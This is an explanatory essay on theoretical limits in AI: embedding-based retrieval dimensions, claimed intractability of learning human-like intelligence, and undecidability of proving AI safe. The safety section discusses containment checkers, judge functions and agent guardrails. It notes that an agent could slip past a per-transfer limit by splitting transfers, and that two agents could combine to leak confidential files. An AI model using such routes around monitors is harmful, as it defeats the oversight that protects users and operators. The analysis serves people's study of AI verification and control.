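Suppose each vector has two numbers and a length of 1, so that it marks a point on a circle. Documents A, B, C and D lie at the north, east, south and west. A query is another point on the circle, and the search returns the two documents nearest to it. Those two are always neighbors, so the search can return A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A. It can never return A and C, or B and D, even if they are the only correct answers. Wherever the four documents lie on the circle, two of the six pairs are not neighbors, and no query can return them.

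A third dimension solves the problem for four documents. If they lie at the corners of a triangular pyramid with equal edges, a query halfway between any two of them retrieves that pair. But with n documents on a sphere, queries can retrieve at most 3n − 6 different pairs. That is nine of the ten pairs for five documents, and 132 of the 1,035 pairs for 46.

With a fourth dimension, every pair becomes possible, however many documents there are. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document x the vector (x, x², x³, x⁴). The query (24, −22, 8, −1) then gives document x a score of

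9 − (x − 1)²(x − 3)².

Documents 1 and 3 score 9, and every other document scores less. Document 2 scores 8, document 4 scores 0 and document 5 scores −55. The same method gives a query for any other pair. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of curve to prove that 2k dimensions are enough to return any set of k documents.

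### Sign rank

Weller and colleagues connect the problem to sign rank, an older mathematical quantity. They use a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, containing +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which the dot products of query and document vectors can all have the same signs as the table's entries. To rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query, a search needs either that many dimensions or one fewer. One fewer is sometimes enough because each query may have its own cutoff score.

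Some tables have an arbitrarily high sign rank, so for every dimension there is a search task that vectors of that dimension cannot handle. This theorem does not limit the number of documents, though it is easy to misread that way. For the table that contains every set of k documents, the sign rank is 2k + 1 for any collection of at least 3k + 1 documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, trace this result to papers from 1985 and 2016. With 1,024 dimensions, a search can in principle return any set of 512 documents from a collection of any size, but not every set of 513.

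Weller and colleagues relied on sign rank in the first version of their paper. In an appendix to the revised version, they acknowledge that the sign rank for all sets of k documents depends only on k, and that sign rank gives a weaker requirement because it leaves no room for error.

### Room for error

Real searches need that room. In the construction above, document 50,000 has a fourth number of about 6 × 10^18. If the right answers are documents 49,998 and 50,000, they outscore document 49,999 by only 1. Computers usually store embeddings with about seven significant digits or fewer, so rounding would erase the difference.

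The revised theorem therefore requires a margin m. All vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must score at least m above a threshold while every irrelevant one scores at least m below it. To return every set of k documents out of n, the dimension d must satisfy

d ≥ ln(number of sets) / ln(1 + 1/m).

The proof bounds the number of queries with different answers that fit into the space. Any two such queries must lie at least 2m apart, because otherwise their scores for the same document would be too close to fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A space of d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/m)^d of them.

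The formula requires only nine dimensions to return every pair from 50,000 documents with a margin of 0.1, and 23 to return every pair from a trillion. The requirement becomes a practical problem when queries have hundreds of correct answers. Returning every set of 500 out of a million documents with nearly the best possible margin takes at least 1,120 dimensions, more than many embedding models have.

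On the positive side, Bangachev and colleagues proved that the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k) and that a dimension proportional to k·log(n/k) is enough to come close to it. This dimension grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, n, which helps explain how vectors of about 1,000 numbers can work for collections of billions. The theorem proves only that such vectors exist, and a model may not be able to compute them from text.

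In real systems, the margin between the best document's score and the runner-up's is often small. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) rounded models' numbers to save memory, and the top search result changed for 14% to 46% of queries. The models had not been trained to widen this margin.

### Fitting vectors to the answers

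Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They ignored language and let an optimizer adjust the query and document vectors directly, using the correct answers, until every pair of documents could be retrieved. They then added documents until the optimizer failed, and extrapolated the resulting curve to the dimensions of real models.

| Dimension | Number of documents at which the method fails |
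|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 45 | 626 |
| 512 | 500,000 (extrapolated) |
| 1,024 | 4 million (extrapolated) |
| 4,096 | 250 million (extrapolated) |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that even the largest embeddings cannot represent all combinations at the scale of the web. The optimizer failed at ten dimensions even though four are enough to represent every pair from any number of documents, so its failure doesn't show that no solution exists. The conclusion also relies on extrapolating the curve to about 90 times the largest dimension tested.

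Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training objective. The original objective compares documents' scores with one another, while theirs pushes each score to the correct side of a threshold. With their objective, the vectors needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The counts in the table are therefore specific to the original training method.

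### The LIMIT data set

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

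The table shows the percentage of relevant documents that each method found. The last three rows are single-vector models at their full dimension of 3,072 or 4,096.

| Method | Top 2 of 46 | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per document) | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
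| Gemini Embedding | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Weller and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model with a long context window, all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once. It answered every query correctly.

Many of the other impossibility theorems predict failure only at enormous or unspecified sizes, but here widely used products failed with 46 documents. The theory was this relevant to practice because it concerns searches for many combinations of the same documents, which ordinary tests, with their few queries, rarely include. When Weller and colleagues built versions of LIMIT with less overlap between the answers, the models did much better. For one model, GritLM, the share of relevant documents found in its top 100 results rose by 50 percentage points.

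But the theorem does not explain the low scores. In the experiment with optimized vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the models have hundreds of times as many. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) nevertheless cites LIMIT as evidence of a "fundamental representational ceiling".

### Why the models fail

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, looked for other causes. LIMIT's long lists of unrelated likes are unusual text, so they trained a single-vector model on part of LIMIT and tested it on the rest. The share of relevant documents that the model ranked in its top ten rose from about 1% to 40%, but its results on MS MARCO, a standard search test, fell by more than 40%. For a multi-vector model, the share rose from 40% to 98%, and results on MS MARCO fell by only about 1%.

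Weller and colleagues had gained far less from training, reaching only 2.8% in the top ten, but they trained on a separate set of attributes. The benefit of training thus depends on how similar the training queries are to the test queries.

S and colleagues also point to how much information one vector has to hold. Suppose each attribute has its own random direction, and a document's vector is the sum of its 48 attribute vectors. A query for one attribute then gives a relevant document a score of about 1 and an irrelevant one about 0, but the other attributes add noise to both scores. With 1,024 dimensions, about 26 of the 50,000 documents would outscore a given relevant one by chance. With 4,096 dimensions, almost none would. Dimension matters here because each document has many attributes, not because there are many possible pairs. The calculation shows that simple addition could produce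 much better vectors for this task than the trained models do.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found a similar gap on 20 data sets. They kept a model's document vectors and used the known answers to calculate the best vector they could find for each query. On nearly every data set, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The exception was a collection of papers about COVID-19, in which a typical query has more than 500 relevant documents. The vectors that models produced from the query text rarely retrieved more than 50%. After training on BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, one model retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for the training queries but only 25% for new ones.

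Wikum and colleagues also prove that good query vectors can be hard to learn. In their artificial task, a small network could compute perfect vectors, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to beat chance. They show in an appendix that a learner with access to individual examples can solve the task quickly with ordinary algebra. The theorem therefore applies only to learning from averages and does not establish that real search tasks are hard.

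### What can replace the single vector

Keyword search effectively has one dimension for every word, so "quokkas" in a query matches the same word in a document. Keyword search takes little compute and did best among the search methods on LIMIT, but it works poorly when the query and the document use different words.

Multi-vector models keep a vector for each token. For every token in the query, the system finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up the similarity scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some ranking tasks a single vector must be exponentially large, while multiple vectors need only a polynomial number of values. This is a worst-case result about tasks built for the proof, though multi-vector models also did better in the paper's experiments. They need more storage and computation, since a document of 100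 tokens needs about 100 vectors instead of one. Compression and faster search methods have reduced these requirements.

A language model can also read the documents together with the query. LIMIT is a small collection, but reading all of it would take about five million tokens, five times the input limit of Claude Fable 5. Systems therefore often use a fast search to select candidates and a slower model to rank them. The slower model cannot recover a document that the fast search missed, and even Promptriever left 81% of the relevant documents out of its top 100. VentureBeat reports that the researchers advise combining keyword and vector search, which makes such misses less likely.

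### Repeated search and memory

The theorem concerns what one query can retrieve, so it does not limit an agent that searches several times. On the circle, the agent can search for A, then for C, and combine the results. It can also split "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", a query that Weller and colleagues quote from an existing data set, into two searches. If a query has five conditions that must all hold, the agent can search for the most distinctive one, then read the results to check the other four.

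Splitting the query does not help with "Who likes Quokkas?", which has only one condition. The agent could switch to keyword search or read more results, but each attempt takes time and tokens. The agent may also stop too early, because nothing in the results indicates that a second relevant document exists.

The same problems affect agents that store their notes as embeddings. The proofs that external memory makes a model Turing-complete assume that the model retrieves exactly the item it needs, but an embedding search returns whatever scores highest. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) found in experiments that stored items became harder to retrieve as similar ones accumulated. This happened when the vectors varied along no more than about 64 independent directions, as they did in the tested models, even though each vector had 384 to 1,024 numbers. An agent can avoid the problem for notes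 it knows it will need by saving them under a file name or a database key, which retrieves the same note however many others are stored.

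## The proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Search, memory and tools extend an already trained model. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no feasible training process can produce human-like intelligence. They say they "formally prove" that creating such a system is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They are arguing against the belief that machine learning will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person.

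### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program from records of human behavior. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia draws the records at random from a distribution D, and they contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. If the task is intractable even under these conditions, they argue, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

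In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits, and a behavior is a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has room for a program of at most K bits. The problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

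The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior would be human-like, so the program only has to beat random guessing by ε(n). Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With d = 1 and situations of 1,000 bits, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points over random guessing is enough.

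### From learning to an NP-hard problem

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a map has a route shorter than 1,000 km. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. They therefore treat NP-hardness as sufficient reason to call a problem intractable, as *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains.

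The proof uses an NP-hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It is also given a size limit k and a guarantee that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of at most k bits predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which case holds.

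Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. The following procedure would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behavior, set K equal to k, and run Ingenia's method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" otherwise.

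For example, suppose the method works one time in ten, and when it works it produces a program that is right 55% of the time. The procedure runs the method 100 times and tests each resulting program on 10,000 fresh samples. In the "perfect" case, all 100 runs would fail only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a successful program gets about 5,500 samples right. In the "chance" case, every program gets about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50, so a cutoff of 5,250 separates the cases almost without error. The procedure is fast if Ingenia's method is fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, Ingenia's method cannot be fast unless programs that may use random numbers can solve every problem in NP quickly.

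### Data made from hidden keys

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from a theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). Hirahara constructs the hard data from random secret keys and a formula that specifies which combinations of keys are enough to recover a hidden bit. Suppose there are four 1,000-bit keys, A, B, C and D, and a sufficient combination must include at least one key from each of three pairs: A and B, B and C, and C and D. To make one example, Hirahara picks a random bit y, splits it into pieces that reveal it only in a sufficient combination, and encrypts each piece with its own key. The encrypted pieces make up the string x.

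A program that contains keys B and C, which take about 2,000 bits to store, can always recover y, but one with too few keys can only guess. Finding the smallest good program therefore means finding the smallest sufficient set of keys, and for long formulas even finding a set close to the smallest is NP-hard.

Much of the difficulty comes from the size limit. In this construction, y depends only on whether an odd number of certain bits of x are 1, and ordinary algebra quickly finds a set of bits that fits the examples. Suppose x has three bits, and the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the third bit but have different answers, so the third bit counts. The first bit counts for the same reason, since 011 and 111 differ only there. If the second bit counted as well, 110 would give 0, so it does not count. For strings of 1,000 bits, about 70,000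 examples are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a rule that is right at least 99% of the time.

Hirahara points out that it is easy to find a rule that fits the data but NP-hard to decide whether the rule can be compressed into a small program. An engineer with slightly more than one bit of program space for each bit of x would succeed on these data. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia can buy more memory, which means a larger K. But nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard when the learner may return an efficient program of any size. Hirahara shows that even a moderate step toward such a proof would settle a major open question about whether NP problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on average.

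The proof could drop the tight size limit if it relied on a cryptographic conjecture instead. The standard assumptions under which AES is hard to learn apply no matter how large a program the learner may return.

### The conclusion about AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may work for very simple situations, but they conclude that scaling it to human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. They therefore consider any system that engineers build in the next few decades to be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They also reject the idea of building separate models of abilities such as language and perception and then combining them. If engineers could do both steps quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole problem, which the theorem rules out.

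NP-hardness cannot support a forecast for the next few decades, because it does not identify the input size at which a problem becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but a program that is wrong in 2^90 of the 2^100 situations that 100 bits can encode is wrong in only about 0.1% of them.

The paper's argument against inevitability is stronger. It is that claiming a search is bound to succeed in practice requires a feasible method guaranteed to find the target. Nobody has such a guarantee for AGI, with or without the theorem, but the search could still succeed without one.

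### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that D first means the distribution of human behavior, but in the proof can mean any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time.

The switch happens in step 1 of the procedure, which runs Ingenia's method on encrypted strings. If the method only has to work on human behavior, it may produce useless programs from these strings. The procedure would then output "chance" when the right answer is "perfect", and there would be no contradiction. If the method has to work on every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn. Computer scientists have known this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

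Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would imply that no one can feasibly train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard data set. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of learning to tell bright images from dark ones by their average brightness.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human abilities apply to an unlimited range of situations, while an image data set is a narrow domain, a difference they stress elsewhere in the paper. But the formal problem does not require generality, and the brightness rule works for images of any size.

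The switch also undermines the claim that Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Perfect data make it easier, but having to learn from arbitrary distributions may make it much harder. *A Theory of Universal Learning*, by Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, describes a similar limit of classical learning theory. Because that theory's guarantees hold for every distribution, they bound only the worst case, and learning from a particular distribution may be much faster.

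### A hard problem with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-hard. A satisfiability problem is a list of conditions, each of which offers several alternatives, and the task is to satisfy all of them at once. For example, a host choosing guests might have these conditions:

- Ann or Bob comes.
- Ann stays away or Cleo comes.
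- Ann stays away or Cleo stays away.
- Bob stays away or Dan comes.

If the host invites Ann, the second condition requires Cleo to come and the third requires Cleo to stay away, so Ann cannot come. Without Ann, the first condition requires Bob, and the fourth then requires Dan. Cleo may come or not.

This method is fast whenever each condition has at most two alternatives, because ruling out one means the other must hold. The host reverses any choice that leads to a contradiction and can keep any other choice permanently. With 1,000 guests and 3,000 conditions, the method needs at most about 12 million checks, although there are about 10^301 possible guest lists.

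The method fails when conditions have three alternatives. If the condition is "Ann, Bob or Cleo comes", leaving Ann out doesn't settle whether Bob or Cleo comes. The host has to guess, and each further guess can double the work. Satisfiability is NP-hard even if no condition has more than three alternatives.

The comparison supports Guerzhoy's objection, because a proof about all satisfiability problems doesn't establish whether a particular list of conditions is hard. But the comparison also shows that structure alone doesn't make a problem easy. A limit of three alternatives is a kind of structure, and it doesn't help. Human behavior has structure too, since chess players follow the rules of chess and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences, but Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown whether this structure makes human behavior feasible to learn.

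### What a repair would need

To repair the proof, someone would have to define the distribution of human behavior mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn. Requiring only that a program can sample the distribution in polynomial time is far too weak, because that also allows strings no person would produce.

Another approach would be to look for hard functions within human behavior. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, so records of what they do could include messages they encrypted by hand. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easier if the records include the intermediate steps. If the records leave out the steps and the secret key, predicting the messages may be impossible, but another person couldn't predict them either, so failure would not show that a program lacks human-like intelligence.

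A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No learner does best on all possible problems, but a suitable bias can make a particular problem much easier. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that leads to AGI, but knows of no proof that none exists.

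### The later exchange

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij thinks it matters that the theorem covers only distributions that a program can sample in polynomial time. This restriction excludes processes that no feasible computation could carry out, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it still allows Hirahara's encrypted data, which a program can generate quickly and which look nothing like human behavior.

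Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in a 2026 journal article, which uses the 2024 proof to argue that machine learning cannot scale up to human cognition. Discussing the article's subject in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, van Rooij says "we can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code".

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that evolution, a physical process, produced organisms that use language. He argues that if producing such organisms is intractable, then either the usual conjectures about NP are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a reasonable challenge to the broad claim that no feasible process can create a human-level mind. It does not directly address AI-by-Learning, because evolution had billions of years and did not start from samples of human behavior.

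### More agents, new information and current models

The theorem covers every fast learning method, so if it applied to human behavior, more computing power would help little. For a method whose running time doubles with each bit added to the situation, 10,000 agents working in parallel could handle situations only about 13 bits longer than one agent could. Giving the finished program a calculator or code interpreter would not avoid the theorem, as long as the tool's code counts toward the size limit.

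The theorem doesn't cover new information from feedback, because Ingenia learns only from samples of what people do. Developers can also let a model attempt a task and train it on the result, such as whether its code passes a test or a proof checker accepts its proof. This feedback can teach a model things that no person has ever done.

AI can also do some of the hardest intellectual work without imitating how people do it. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, did not work the way a group of mathematicians would, so their success does not show that anyone has solved AI-by-Learning.

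The performance of current models contradicts one of the paper's claims, that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's "low standard" of beating chance slightly. A random string of 1,000 characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly to just 1% of everyday questions would beat chance by nearly a full percentage point. Current models do far better than that, even with prompts of many thousands of words. Their performance cannot refute the theorem, which concerns arbitrary distributions and situations of unlimited length, but it is evidence against applying the theorem to the questions people ask. Rigorous tests may still find many differences between models and people, though the theorem's standard does not require a close match.

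## Undecidability and the claim that AI cannot be proved safe

Before engineers switch on an advanced AI system, they would like a guarantee that it will do no harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can provide this guarantee for a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than the best human minds. Their proof adds one step to the halting problem, which no program can solve for every program.

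### A program that does harm only if another one stops

The proof uses a small program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then carries out a fixed harmful action. T runs in isolation and cannot do harm itself, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program will harm people when it runs on a given input. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we could give the checker HaltHarm, a program that simulates T on I and then harms people if T stops. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

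For example, if T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, HaltHarm is harmless, but nobody could establish that without proving the theorem. Simulating HaltHarm would not help, because the simulation would eventually show the harm if T stops, but would run forever without ruling out later harm if T never stops.

Henry Gordon Rice had proved a much more general result in 1951. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's behavior and that some programs have and others lack. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

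The proof follows the same pattern. Suppose an endless loop lacks the property (if it doesn't, the proof uses the opposite property), and let G be some program that has it. We can then build a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves like G. The new program has the property if T stops, because it then behaves exactly like G, and lacks it if T never stops, because it is then an endless loop. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

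Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an if-then-else instruction. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that safety is a property of a system's behavior, so the theorem covers it. But a property of the text can guarantee a property of the behavior. A program with no means of using the network will never send anything over it, and a checker can confirm this without predicting anything else about the program.

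Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, since "displays superintelligence" is a property of behavior too. The theorem rules out a program that could detect intelligence in any piece of code. But people usually judge intelligence by setting tasks, and a system can demonstrate its ability by solving a very hard problem.

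### All programs or one program

To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and has at least one harmful action available. The proof doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence, so an ordinary computer that controls something dangerous also meets both conditions. They note that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle that question.

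*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers need to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that general guarantees are out of reach but accepts that impossibility results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

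The reply is correct but incomplete, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and no procedure can determine for every input whether it will do harm. A similar problem arises when a user asks an agent with a code interpreter to run a program and delete a database once the program finishes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that when a fixed language model is combined with a general computing device, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the agent will run a given dangerous program or any other program that does the same thing.

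CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Agents would now lose much of what they can do, because it depends on writing and running code. They would lose less if engineers limited the effects of the code instead. The system can run the user's program in isolation for at most an hour and require a person's approval for any deletion. Nobody then has to predict whether the program will stop, because the database is safe until someone approves the deletion.

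A single program can still be very hard to analyze. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before stopping among all those with the same number of internal states. At the time of their paper, about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024 and checked the proof by computer. No single method works for every number of states, so larger machines will keep requiring new ideas.

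### Rejecting whatever the checker cannot prove

The theorem assumes a checker that approves every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. If the checker may reject harmless programs, it can avoid ever approving a harmful one. For example, it could spend an hour searching for a proof that a program is safe and reject the program if it finds none.

Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the 2021 paper, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that the problem makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That is too strong for a checker with a time limit, which always gives an answer. The paper makes a weaker claim, that the best case in practice is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. This qualification is missing from an earlier version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Even the weaker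 claim is more pessimistic than necessary, because a checker can be cautious enough that its only errors are rejections of harmless programs.

A checker that never approves a harmful program must leave some harmless programs unapproved forever, which makes it less useful. Suppose instead that it eventually approved every harmless program. We could run it on HaltHarm while also running T. Either T would stop or the checker would approve HaltHarm, so we would always learn whether T stops, which is impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies this kind of limit to the gatekeepers of AI agents. Adding a rule to cover one missed program always leaves others unapproved.

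For ordinary software, a checker that rejects some correct programs often does little harm, because programmers can rewrite them. The Java compiler, for example, rejects some correct programs because it cannot establish that a variable will have a value when the program uses it. The programmer then adds a line that gives the variable a value. A developer can also add a time limit to a loop, or supply a proof of safety with the program so that the checker only has to verify the proof.

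A checker that accepts only what it can prove safe rejects some safe programs, but it would reject nearly every useful language model, because nobody knows how to prove that billions of trained weights will never produce harmful text. Undecidability isn't the cause, since a forward pass always finishes. Proofs are more promising for the software around the model. They could show, for instance, that an agent cannot reach a company's payment system whatever text the model produces.

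Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification, the use of mathematical proofs to check software, partly because a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language. CSER counters that researchers have already verified an operating system. Nearly all practical programming languages are Turing-complete, but it is easy to use them to write programs that a checker can approve.

### Systems built to stop

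Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, conclude that safety should come from a system's design rather than from checks after it is built. They propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of a neural network finishes after a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers does too. Engineers can build any number of different systems this way without analyzing arbitrary programs.

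They suppose that developers have a judge function, a program that reads an input and an output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". To verify a model completely, one could run it on every possible input and judge each output. This is decidable but infeasible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens.

Judging each output as the model produces it takes much less work. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed response that the judge accepts, so the system satisfies the judge on every input, including untested ones. The system has to run the judge every time, and users sometimes get a useless reply. The guarantee also requires the judge to finish, and it is only as good as the judge's definition of acceptable.

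An agent needs more than this, because it can run a model in an endless loop even if the model finishes every time. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the process after a set number of steps. They also suggest subtracting a steadily growing time penalty from the agent's reward, so that continuing would eventually score worse than stopping, whatever the reward. They say that the penalty guarantees halting, but it does so only if the agent maximizes that score, and they show that whether an arbitrary AI pursues its intended goal is undecidable. A counter outside the model works regardless of the model's goals.

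Melo and colleagues claim that a system's other properties become decidable once it always halts, but this also requires a limit on the number of possible inputs. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and print "harm" if T has stopped by then and "safe" otherwise. This program halts for every n, but it prints "harm" for some n if and only if T eventually stops, so no general method can determine whether such programs ever print "harm". A context window limits the possible inputs for a single reply, and an agent needs a similar limit on everything it reads during a task. Halting does not make a system aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intended, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, but only makes the question of whether it is aligned answerable in principle.

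### What certainty costs

If a program's running time and input size are limited, a checker can settle any well-defined question about its behavior by trying every case, but there may be no faster method. A program could run a much faster checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, as in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. Predicting what a program does on one input can therefore take about as much work as running it, and covering all inputs can take vastly more.

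Franco and Gershenson prove that verifying an agent's safety is PSPACE-complete if its context, its running time and the values it uses are limited. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and all known methods for solving them take exponential time in the worst case. Verification is this hard even if the checker has a full description of the agent.

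The obstacle to finding out whether a program on a finite computer stops is time rather than memory. Melo and colleagues say that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one, but a checker with roughly twice the computer's memory can simulate it and count its steps until it must have repeated a state. They suggest limiting the number of steps to something like 2^80. Even that would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

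These costs are for the worst case, and a proof can sometimes avoid them by using a property that every step preserves.

Safety is also harder to prove for groups of agents. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but cannot send messages outside the company, and another can send messages but cannot read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can if the first passes the file's contents to the second. A developer therefore has to check the whole group, which can have far more states than any single agent. Two agents with a million possible states each have up to a trillion combined states.

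Other theorems concern filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Franco and Gershenson likewise conclude that guardrails, blacklists and whitelists cannot be perfect.

### Saying what harm is

In HaltHarm, harm is a single command that everyone recognizes. This makes the theorem stronger, because prediction is impossible even when the definition of harm is clear. In practice, defining harm may be the harder problem. Opening a valve is harmless if the tank is empty and deadly if someone is working inside. A checker that sees only the program cannot distinguish these cases, however simple the program is.

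A judge function that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many outputs. If it rejects bank transfers above $1,000, an agent can still move $100,000 in 100 transfers of $1,000. The judge could add up the transfers, but its designers would have to think of that in advance. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty of their approach. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes a similar point about current training methods. Developers may use human preferences or written principles to tell a model what is acceptable, but those preferences or principles have to be right.

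Learning the definition from human behavior also has limits. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes a theorem that behavior alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Choosing between these explanations requires extra assumptions, such as that most players want to win. People routinely make such assumptions about one another. The theorem shows that a learner needs them too, but it does not show that the learner must fail.

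### From no guarantee to no control

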